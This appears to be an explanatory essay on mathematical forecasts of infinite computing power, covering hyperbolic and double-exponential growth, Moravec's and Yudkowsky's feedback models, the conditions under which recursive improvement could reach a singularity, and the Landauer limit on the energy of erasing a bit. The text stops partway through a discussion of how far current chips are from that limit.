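# Forecasts of infinite computing power and the physical limits on computation

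## What it means to forecast unlimited computing power

Computing power is the rate at which a machine, or a group of machines, carries out elementary operations such as addition and multiplication. It has risen steeply since the first electronic computers. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, compares Colossus, a British code-breaking machine of 1943, with the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. It credits Colossus with 5 × 10⁵ operations per second, while TaihuLight peaked at 9 × 10¹⁶ in 2016. On those figures, the speed of a leading machine doubled about every two years for 73 years, though the comparison is loose because Colossus counted and compared symbols and did no general arithmetic.

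Some mathematical models extend this growth until computing power becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec's equations for computer speed have one, and so do several economists' models of automated research. No real machine can reach infinite computing power, because energy, heat, the properties of matter and the speed of light all set finite limits. Knowing that these limits exist doesn't settle how distant they are, or what a model that ignores them is still useful for.

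The phrase "exponential to infinity" is contradictory, because a quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage every year and always stays finite. In *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, the physicist Richard Jones gives the example of a team of engineers who make their device 20% better each year. Its performance grows exponentially as long as they succeed, but it could become infinite only if the yearly percentage itself kept rising. Anyone who names a year in which computing power becomes infinite is therefore relying on a different equation, perhaps without noticing.

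Hardly anybody who names a year when computing power will become infinite means it literally. The infinity comes from the equations people choose. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", and only one of them is infinite progress in finite time, which he says few if any people find plausible. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a singularity, rejects that reading of his work. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he explains that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant".

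### Four growth laws

Let A(t) be the amount of computing power at time t, in units that make A equal to 1 at the start.

Exponential growth has the formula A(t) = e^(gt), where g is the growth rate, and a constant doubling time of ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten writes that a quantity growing 1% a year doubles in about 70 years and one growing 3% a year doubles in about 23. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months, corresponds in his account to growth of about 60% a year.

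In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. One form is A(t) = exp(a(e^(bt) − 1)), where a and b are positive constants. The doubling time at time t is roughly ln 2/(ab·e^(bt)), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Double-exponential growth is therefore superexponential, as is any growth whose doubling time shrinks, but A(t) is finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Its formula is A(t) = C/(T − t)^k, where T is the date of the singularity and C and k are positive constants. When k is 1, each doubling takes half the time remaining before T, so infinitely many doublings fit in before that date.

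Logistic growth, A(t) = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt)), is almost exponential at first and levels off at a ceiling K. The doubling time starts near ln 2/r and lengthens, and once A passes K/2 it cannot double again.

The table shows one example of each law. All four start at 1 and first double after five years. The hyperbola has its singularity at year 10, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential: 2^(t/5) | Double exponential: 2^(2^(t/5) − 1) | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) | Logistic: 100/(1 + 99e^(−0.1407t)) |
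|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | infinite | 4.0 |
| 20 | 16 | 32,768 | −1 | 14 |
| 30 | 64 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | −0.5 | 41 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | −0.25 | 92 |

For the first ten years, the exponential and logistic curves differ by at most 1%, and no realistic set of measurements from that period could tell them apart. After year 10, the hyperbola gives negative values, which are meaningless as amounts of computing power.

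The double exponential never reaches infinity, although it dwarfs everything else in the later rows and is easily mistaken for growth that does. Its doublings take 5 years, then 2.9, 2.1 and 1.6, and they keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit. The hyperbola's doublings take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, and all of them together last exactly ten years. Economists call these two kinds of growth Type I and Type II growth explosions. As Trammell and Korinek explain in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, the growth rate in a Type I explosion rises without bound over time, whereas a Type II explosion produces infinite output in finite time.

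A rising growth rate is weak evidence of a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the quantity follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. Francis Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* reports that the measured speed of information transmission grew much faster than exponentially over two centuries, and calls this growth "possibly hyperbolic". It is only "possibly" hyperbolic because a finite stretch of fast growth fits several of these laws.

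### What people measure when they measure computing power

Growth on this scale is easiest to count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. TaihuLight is a little over eleven orders of magnitude faster than Colossus.

The most direct measure of computing power is the number of operations one machine performs per second. For numerical work, the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation on numbers in a form of scientific notation. Quantum mechanics limits how often a machine with a given energy can change its state, and the speed of light limits how fast its parts can exchange results.

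Engineers also count operations per joule, the standard unit of energy. The Landauer limit, which is the least heat a computer can release when it erases one bit of information, applies to this measure.

Many popular charts measure computing power in operations per dollar. No constant of nature fixes this measure directly, because markets set prices, but physics still limits it through the cost of electricity. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the average cost of electricity near $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. At that price a dollar buys 18 million joules, so operations per dollar cannot exceed 18 million times operations per joule, even if the hardware is free.

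Another measure of computing power is the world's installed total, the operations per second of all machines combined. Power supply, waste heat disposal and the amount of matter within reach limit this total. In the very long run, so does the speed of travel to more matter.

Forecasters sometimes multiply computing power by software efficiency and call the product effective compute. Hardware limits cap only the computing power. Better software can do the same task in fewer operations, but each task requires some minimum number.

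These quantities grow at different speeds, so the doubling time of one cannot be used to infer that of another. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 5.3 months for the computing used to train leading AI models between 2010 and 2024, and 9.8 months for the total computing capacity of installed chips made by Nvidia, the largest supplier. The 5.3-month figure is based on the number of operations per training run, which a company can increase by running the same machines for longer. Both figures come from regressions that fit a single doubling time to the whole period, so they do not show whether the doubling time changed during it.

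According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The doubling time has therefore lengthened from under five months to about nine, whereas in superexponential growth it would shorten. A surge of buying after the release of ChatGPT inflated the 2023 figure, so the slowdown does not prove that growth has a ceiling.

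The distinction between counts and rates also applies to energy and power. Energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is energy per second, measured in watts, or joules per second. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* mixes the two when it gives "world power" as around 30,000 terawatt-hours per year, which is the quantity of energy used over a year. Dividing by the 8,766 hours in a year gives an average power of about 3.4 terawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips together match more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors and need over 10 gigawatts. At 10 gigawatts, they would use about 88 terawatt-hours in a year, or 0.3% of the 30,000.

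Total installed computing power, in operations per second, equals electrical power in watts multiplied by operations per joule, so growth must come from more watts, better energy efficiency, or both. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* puts the improvement in energy efficiency at around 40% a year. If the computing capacity added each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency grows 1.4-fold, the electrical power drawn by the new chips must grow about 1.8-fold a year. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

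*Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* (Beenakker, 2007) matches each of the three main limits to a constant of nature. The speed of light, c (about 3.0 × 10⁸ metres per second), limits how fast information can travel. Boltzmann's constant, k (about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), relates temperature to energy and determines the heat released by erasing a bit. Planck's constant, h (about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), sets the scale of quantum effects and therefore how many operations per second a given amount of energy can support.

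### Three tests of a forecast

People can object to a growth forecast's mathematics, its physics or its accuracy, and those who argue about infinite computing power often switch between these objections.

A forecast passes the mathematical test if its formula has a meaningful value on every date it covers. Exponential, double-exponential and logistic curves always pass. A hyperbola passes only if the forecast ends before T.

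The physical test is whether the values could occur. An exponential forecast can fail it even though every value is finite. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how governments might verify limits on AI, the world's installed computing power doubles every six months, with no ceiling in the equation. A century of this growth is 200 doublings, or a factor of about 10⁶⁰. If the total started at 15 million H100 equivalents, every atom in the Earth would then have to do the work of more than 10¹⁷ H100s, far beyond the quantum limit on what an atom can do.

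Whether an infinite value is possible depends on the measure. Ord gives the example of mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes. Operations per dollar would become infinite if somebody gave computing away. An infinite number of operations per second, however, would mean that operations take no time at all.

A model needs to be accurate only over the range in which people use it. *Agreements Have a Clock* follows AI from the automation of machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field, which takes about 18 months in its standard calibration. Computing power doubles three times in that period. Whether that eightfold increase is right depends on chip orders and construction schedules, and the absurd result the model gives for a century later has no bearing on it.

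The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whom Sandberg quotes, required that a plausible law of knowledge growth never produce infinite knowledge in finite time, and that knowledge never start from zero at a finite date in the past. Of the power laws they examined, only exponential growth met both conditions. Sandberg replies that such an abstract model need not hold for all time, and that one with a singularity may describe present and near-future growth well until it "leaves the domain of applicability". In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2026, and the fit later failed.

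Sandberg seems right about this, but anyone using a model that may break down should have some idea of where. Physicists often do. Richard Jones describes Sam Edwards's theory of polymers, which treats a long molecule as a thread that wiggles at every scale, however small. The theory produces unphysical infinities, but it works very well for anything larger than an atom, and the reason it stops there is well understood. The physical limits on computing supply a similar boundary, though only an outer one, since growth can stop long before reaching it. In its discussion of transformative AI, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says that infinite output in finite time is physically impossible but that a strong acceleration of growth is possible.

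Ord points out that a hyperbola will probably fail at an earlier date than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level of capability. Suppose that the true ceiling were a million times the starting level. The hyperbola in the table reaches a million about five minutes before its singularity at the end of year 10, so in principle it could stay accurate for nearly the whole decade and across six orders of magnitude. But the last tenfold increase would take 47 minutes, and no chip factory could build nine times the existing stock of computers in that time. Growth would fall behind the curve well below the ceiling, once the rounds of improvement could not get any shorter.

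## How feedback makes a growth equation reach infinity

A growth equation can reach infinity when the growing quantity also speeds up its own growth. For computers, the best-known argument of this kind comes from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He announced the essay to a mailing list in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), and *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reprints the essay's opening lines.

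### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The essay starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. It restates this as a doubling every two years of work, then every two subjective years of work, where a subjective year is the amount of thinking a person does in a year. Researchers running as software at twice human speed would do that much thinking in six months.

Suppose that AI reaches human equivalence and takes over the research. Two years later, computing speed doubles. The next doubling takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and six weeks. The total time for the first n doublings is 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, which approaches but never exceeds four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

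The lines that Papworth reprints end in the word "Singularity" but do not add up the series. Kitchen (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, quotes a blunter version from the day before Yudkowsky's announcement: "Computer power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence." Ord credits the series to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

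The argument depends on replacing calendar years with subjective years. Yudkowsky concedes in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) that past data cannot test this step. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so a calendar year has always been one subjective year for researchers.

William Kitchen thought the step was wrong. Engineers already used computers to design computers, including simulators, design checkers and software that routes the wiring, so faster machines were already speeding up the research behind the existing trend. He thought AI researchers might shorten the doubling time, but he expected it to stay constant after that.

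Yudkowsky doubted that this existing feedback had much effect. He imagined Intel's engineers working with ten-year-old computers, or receiving sealed machines from ten years in the future. He guessed that the 18-month doubling time would change by about a month either way, because computer speed was not what limited chip research. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky answered that a cluster of old machines could do it. Yudkowsky had no inside knowledge of Intel, and neither he nor the commenter produced measurements.

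Kitchen and Yudkowsky's disagreement affects how much anyone can learn from past growth. If Kitchen is right, Moore's law already includes the feedback, and growth was still roughly exponential, which is evidence against a singularity. If Yudkowsky is right, strong feedback begins only when the researchers themselves run on the chips they design, so past growth is no guide to what happens then. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and did not offer it as a prediction.

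### Moravec's equations

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) expresses the argument as differential equations, which describe how fast a quantity changes at each moment. (Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had popularised the idea of a technological singularity.) The model relates the world's knowledge, W, to computer speed, V. Moravec assumed that adding a given amount of knowledge always multiplies computer speed by the same factor. With units chosen to avoid constants, this gives V = e^W.

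If a fixed number of people do the research without help from computers, knowledge grows at a constant rate, dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2.

If computers do all the research, knowledge (W) grows in proportion to their speed (V), so dW/dt = V = e^W. Dividing both sides by e^W gives e^(−W) dW = dt. Integrating gives −e^(−W) = t, if we set the clock so that the constant of integration is zero. So e^(−W) = −t, and V = −1/t. Time is negative before the singularity, which comes at t = 0. Speed is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1 and 100 at t = −0.01. This is a hyperbola, with C and k both equal to 1.

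If human researchers double computer speed every two years, as in Yudkowsky's series, one unit of time in Moravec's equation is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years. Moravec's computers take that long to go from human equivalence to infinite speed. Yudkowsky's take four years because the research moves to faster machines only after each doubling is complete, whereas Moravec's speed up continuously.

Moravec considered a mixed case the most realistic. People keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which is almost exactly e^t long before the singularity and almost exactly −1/t close to it. People and computers contribute equally when V = 1, at t = −ln 2. If Moore's law doubles computer speed every two years, the singularity would follow two years after computers began to contribute as much as people. It would be hard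 to see coming from the speed of the machines, which would be only 10% above the old trend about seven years before the singularity.

After deriving these results, Moravec wrote that V = e^W "is surely too optimistic". The equation treats every innovation as independent, so a better sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a new type of circuit each multiply the effect of the others. In practice, new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computation.

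He therefore tried weaker assumptions. The singularity remained when he replaced e^W with e^√W, and again with the fourth root of W. It disappeared only when he made speed proportional to knowledge (V = W), which gives the equation dW/dt = 1 + W, whose solution is exponential.

The infinity returns when V = W². Moravec arrived at this case by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so the world's total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. Then dW/dt = 1 + W², which gives W = tan t and V = tan² t, both of which become infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. Neither source of growth would produce a singularity alone. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) describes an economic growth model with the same property, in which factors of production that don't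 produce a singularity separately do so in combination.

### Where the threshold lies

Moravec was surprised to find the threshold somewhere between V = W and V = W², where he had expected growth to be tame. Ord gives a general test for locating it. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f is any rule that connects the amount of computing power to its rate of growth. Climbing from A to A + dA takes dA/f(A) units of time. The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity is therefore

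T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite and f stays positive as A grows, A becomes infinite at time T. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A^r and a starting level of 1, the integral equals 1/(r − 1) when r is above 1 and is infinite when r is 1 or less.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had reached the same result for powers more directly. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, which is barely above 1 when n is large, and solved dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) with x = 1 at the start. Separating the variables and integrating gives n(1 − x^(−1/n)) = t, and rearranging gives x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ, which is infinite at t = n. A larger n delays the singularity, but it still happens at a finite time. The formula becomes e^t only in the limit as n goes to infinity, where the exponent is exactly 1.

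In every row of the table, computing power starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate corresponding to a two-year doubling time.

| Exponent | Computing power after 20 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | never |
| 1.001 | 1,049 | year 2,885 |
| 1.01 | 1,317 | year 289 |
| 1.1 | 135,000 | year 29 |
| 2 | none (singularity already past) | year 2.9 |

With an exponent of 1.1, n is 10. Computing power reaches 1,024 after about 14 years, halfway to the singularity. It passes 10¹⁰ after 26 years and 10²⁰ after 28 years and seven months, and becomes infinite about three and a half months later.

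The first two rows differ by only 2.4% after 20 years, although only one of the curves ever reaches infinity. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are too noisy to show which side of the threshold a process is on if it is near the threshold. The blow-up condition also depends on f all the way to infinity, so returns measured over a finite range cannot establish whether it holds unless the forecaster assumes a formula for the rest.

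Moravec then looked for a rule that rises slightly faster than x but more slowly than any power of x above the first, and tried dx/dt = x(1 + log x), with natural logarithms. If L = log x, the rate of change of L is the growth rate of x, which is 1 + L. The solution is therefore L = e^t − 1, or x = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential with no singularity. When he squared the factor (1 + log x), the solution became exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1.

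Economists' models of automated research often reach the threshold by raising the level of technology to a power. Ord starts from a standard equation for the growth of technology, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), in which L now stands for the amount of research labour and δ for its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is less than 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The positive number β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a constant number of human researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. If A is instead the efficiency of AI software and AI supplies all the labour, then L is computing power C multiplied by A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

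The exponent of A is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.4, the exponent would be 1.2 and the model would have a singularity even with C held constant. If the two values were swapped, the exponent would be 0.8 and growth would be slower than exponential. Effective compute becomes infinite in this model, while the number of operations the hardware performs per second stays the same.

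### Kurzweil's finite curve

Kurzweil discussed the mathematics with Moravec and Vinge in a published exchange in 2003. He accepted that powers above 1 lead to a singularity but rejected them as a description of technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy". He also thought that the historical data matched a double exponential.

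He derived the double exponential in two ways. One starts with computer speed proportional to knowledge, as in Moravec's V = W, and adds that the resources people spend on computing grow exponentially by themselves. The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to those resources, so it rises exponentially too. The other derivation uses the equation dW/dt = W + W log W, which is Moravec's double exponential in different letters. Kurzweil justified the extra term by analogy with a network of n users, whose total value he took to be proportional to n log n. (He gave the solution as exp(e^t), which leaves out Moravec's −1. The slip multiplies the answer by about 2.7 and does not affect the argument.)

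Ord thinks that a rule like A log A could arise in AI research if each researcher benefits a little from the size of the whole research community. But only a narrow range of rules lies between exponential growth and a singularity, and duplicated effort or a shortage of new ideas could easily push growth out of that range. Replacing the logarithm with even a small power of W would bring the singularity back, so the network analogy has to be almost exactly right.

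The data also don't settle whether the growth is double-exponential or hyperbolic. According to Kurzweil, computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he wrote. In double-exponential growth, the doubling time should shrink by a constant ratio over equal periods, from three years to two and then to about 1.3. In hyperbolic growth, it should shrink by a constant amount, from three years to two to one. Taken literally, with the dates rounded to 1900, 1950 and 2000, his figures fit a hyperbola with a singularity in 2050 better than the double exponential he preferred, but three rounded numbers can't support either conclusion.

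The remaining argument, from finite resources, doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. In the epilogue to the same book, Kurzweil says that the Singularity "does not achieve infinite levels of computation" and puts the capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. He then speculates that a future civilisation might exceed any finite level by creating and colonising other universes, but he offers no mechanism.

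### Friction

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited comments for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford replied that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He was thinking of resistance from glitches and failures of power or support. *Singularity: remarks on Benford's comments*, a mailing-list response, reproduces his remark.

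It is always possible to remove a singularity by adding some resistive term, but most of the obvious ones don't remove it. If computing power, A, starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite at t = 1. If breakdowns waste 90% of all growth, the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.1A², and the singularity moves to t = 10. Subtracting a loss proportional to computing power, such as 0.5A, from the original equation moves it to about t = 1.39. Ord likewise finds that small changes to the growth rule usually don't prevent the singularity unless they stop growth entirely at some level.

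To prevent the infinity, the resistance must catch up with the growth as A increases. Subtracting A³/1,000,000 does this. At the start it reduces growth by only one part in a million, but the two terms are equal when A reaches a million, and growth stops there. So Benford's objection works only if some resistance grows faster than the benefits of feedback. Random glitches might not create such resistance, but a shortage of electricity or a limit on cooling would.

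Felten's series for Princeton CITP gives a reason to think feedback may be weak to begin with. He plots the strength of chess programs in Elo points, a rating system in which a player 100 points ahead can expect to win about 64% of the time. The programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although their computing capacity and algorithms both improved exponentially. If exponential improvements in inputs produce only linear gains in ability, an AI that designs its successor may not improve on itself enough to speed up the next round of design.

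Ord objects to this kind of reading because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one, but the choice doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite on the same date. Chess programs do not design computers, so the chart describes growth without a feedback loop and cannot show what a loop would do.

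### The time for one turn of the loop

All of Moravec's equations assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists. But people have to design, make, install and start using a new chip before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity can happen.

Suppose first that every turn takes the same time. If Aₙ is the level of computing power after n turns, then Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ). With f(A) = A², starting from 1, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The solution of the corresponding differential equation becomes infinite at t = 1, when this sequence has reached 2. The sequence grows double-exponentially but never becomes infinite, because only finitely many turns fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true however steeply f rises.

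A singularity requires infinitely many turns of the feedback loop in a finite time. If Tₙ is the duration of the nth turn, the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … must be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many ever-shorter stages. Computing power must also grow without bound over these turns. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if both conditions hold.

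The size of each improvement matters little. If the nth turn takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 100 years, and computing power becomes infinite by then even if the nth turn adds only 1/n to it.

Yudkowsky's series satisfies both conditions, because each turn doubles the speed and takes half as long as the one before. Moravec noticed that much slower progress would also be enough. If the machines of the nth generation were n² times as fast as the first, and the first turn took two years, all the turns together would take about 3.3 years. If they were only n times as fast, the total time would be infinite.

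A shrinking doubling time isn't enough to make growth singular, meaning that computing power reaches infinity in a finite time. The doubling time for one turn is Tₙ/log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁), where Tₙ is the generation time (the length of the turn) and Aₙ is the computing power at the end of it. If each turn multiplies computing power by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero even if every turn takes a year. Growth is then superexponential, but it can become singular only if the generation time falls too.

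Generation times vary with the kind of improvement. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software tools around it, to months, for a better way to train a model, to decades, for a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The fast loops improve only a small part of the whole, and he expects them to run out of improvements soon if the slower parts stay as they are. Chip-making is hard to speed up because wafers go through a long sequence of physical and chemical steps, and faster thinking does not make a chemical reaction run faster. Experiments are also hard to speed up when researchers have to wait for a result from the physical world.

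Yudkowsky's 2008 version assumes that the robots, sensors and tools used by its computer-based researchers speed up along with the chips. He noted that if this equipment were the bottleneck, the equation would have to use its rate of progress instead of that of computers. He also considered a period in which research stalls. For researchers running 64 times as fast as people, ten subjective years without progress would take only about eight weeks of calendar time. Running researchers faster shortens delays spent thinking, but it does not shorten the time a material must spend in a furnace or a chemical bath.

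Even a short fixed delay keeps the growth finite. Suppose that each two-year doubling in Yudkowsky's series consists of 21 months of research, which speeds up with the computers, and three months of manufacturing, which doesn't. The doublings then take 24 months, 13.5, 8.25, 5.6 and so on, approaching three months instead of zero. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, computing speed has risen eightfold.

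Growth is still very fast. By year 10, speed has doubled 26 times and is 67 million times its starting value. Steady doubling every two years would have multiplied it by only 32. Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if it happens, to follow roughly this pattern. Growth would begin as an exponential at the pace of human research, turn superexponential while generation times fell, and settle into a faster exponential once they could fall no further. Later it would level off at some ceiling. He thinks generation times are very unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero, and nothing in the history of chip-making suggests that they can.

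This growth would look different to observers inside and outside the process. *Can Intelligence Explode* (Hutter, 2012) separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence and compares what participants and ordinary human observers would experience. In Yudkowsky's original series, people outside would see the doublings speed up until they became infinitely fast. The researchers inside would notice no acceleration, because each doubling would take two years by their own clocks, indefinitely. They would see the planets move ever more slowly.

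With manufacturing fixed at three months, people outside would see computing speed settle into doubling every three months, while those inside would see progress almost stop, because after 20 doublings they would wait about 262,000 subjective years for the next batch of chips.

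## The minimum energy of a computing step

Energy limits how far computing power can grow, at least for ordinary computers, whereas a manufacturing delay only slows the growth. The reason is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that this limit applies to every kind of memory.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A memory can store one bit as the position of a particle, with left meaning 0 and right meaning 1. If the two positions are equally likely, the memory's entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting the memory to 0 means forcing the particle to the left, whichever side it started on. Only one state is then possible, so the entropy is zero.

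The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory lost. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Resetting a bit has a minimum energy because the reset has to work without using the starting value. Flipping a bit has no such minimum, since the old value can be recovered from the new one. In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) call an operation logically irreversible if its output does not determine its input. Most of the basic operations in a computer are irreversible in this sense. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and returns one, and a result of 0 could have come from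 three different inputs. With random inputs, the gate loses about 1.19 bits of information on average.

### Testing the limit

For half a century nobody tested the principle, partly because 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat to detect directly. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) explains that physicists instead track a particle and use its path and the forces on it to calculate how much heat it gives off.

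The first test, in 2012, used a silica bead two micrometres wide in water. Bérut and colleagues held the bead with a laser beam that switched between two points 10,000 times a second, which created two traps with a barrier between them. At full height, the barrier would have kept the bead in its trap for about 50 minutes. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead towards the trap that represented 0, and raised the barrier again.

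Slower erasures released less heat. On the team's fitted curve, a 5-second push released about 2.3 kT and a 40-second push about 0.9 kT. Extrapolated to an infinitely slow push, the data gave 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical limit of kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. However, each measurement was uncertain by about 0.15 kT, and the averages covered only runs in which the bead ended up in the correct trap. The team also left out the heat from moving the barrier, which was about 10% of the limit in simulations. The limit holds only on average, and in some runs the bead released less heat than kT ln 2 because random collisions with water molecules pushed it the right way.

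Later experiments are more precise. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, store a bit in the bending of a tiny cantilever that vibrates about 1,090 times a second in air. Their group had already reached the Landauer limit to within 1% with this kind of device, by taking about a fifth of a second for each erasure. They then trained a neural network to find ways of erasing the bit quickly with less work. For an erasure lasting one vibration, the network's method needed about a quarter of the work of the standard method. Very fast erasure still takes more work than the limit of kT ln 2, because the heat has no time to escape. Squeezing two states into one then doubles the temperature of the memory, which takes kT of work, or 44% more than the limit.

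Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, erased a bit on a similar cantilever with an average measured work of 0.78 kT ln 2. This figure is below the limit because it leaves out the work needed to erase the memory of the electronic controller. The controller created the two resting positions by switching a voltage whenever the cantilever crossed the midpoint. When it switched slightly late, each crossing drew energy out of the cantilever and cooled it. To switch late, the controller has to store which side the cantilever came from. In the extreme case that Dago and Bellon describe, the measured work would be zero and erasing the controller's memory would take exactly kT ln 2.

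Physicists have also tested the principle in quantum systems. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) confirmed a modified form of it with one trapped ion. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2024), Aimet, Tajik and colleagues raised a barrier between two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms and used interference patterns to reconstruct the quantum state as it changed. They treated one stretch of the gas as a memory and the rest as its surroundings, and found that the changes in entropy and energy agreed with theory.

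SciTechDaily's *The Quantum Price of Forgetting* (2025) overstates the result by presenting it as the first measurement of the energy cost of deleting information. The experiment tested a more general balance between entropy and energy. It did not reset a bit, and the energy passing into the surroundings contributed little to that balance.

*Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues, 2026) proves that the minimum energy for erasing a bit is the same for quantum and ordinary bits, and that reaching it takes unlimited time, energy or complexity. With limited resources, the quantum bit is harder to erase. An ordinary bit consists of many particles, and the state of the majority in effect determines its value, so a weak push on all of them at once can reset it quickly and reliably.

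### How far chips are from the limit

Nvidia's H100 processor performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). That is 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, about 250 million times kT ln 2.

This ratio makes the chip look worse than it is, because one FLOP erases many bits. Replacing two 16-bit numbers with one 16-bit result loses at least 16 bits, and the circuit erases many more in intermediate results. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each operation on 4-bit numbers. They assume that the number of switches grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation would need 16 times as many, or 480 to 48,000. The last three rows of the table use this range and its geometric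 midpoint, and assume that each switch erases one bit.

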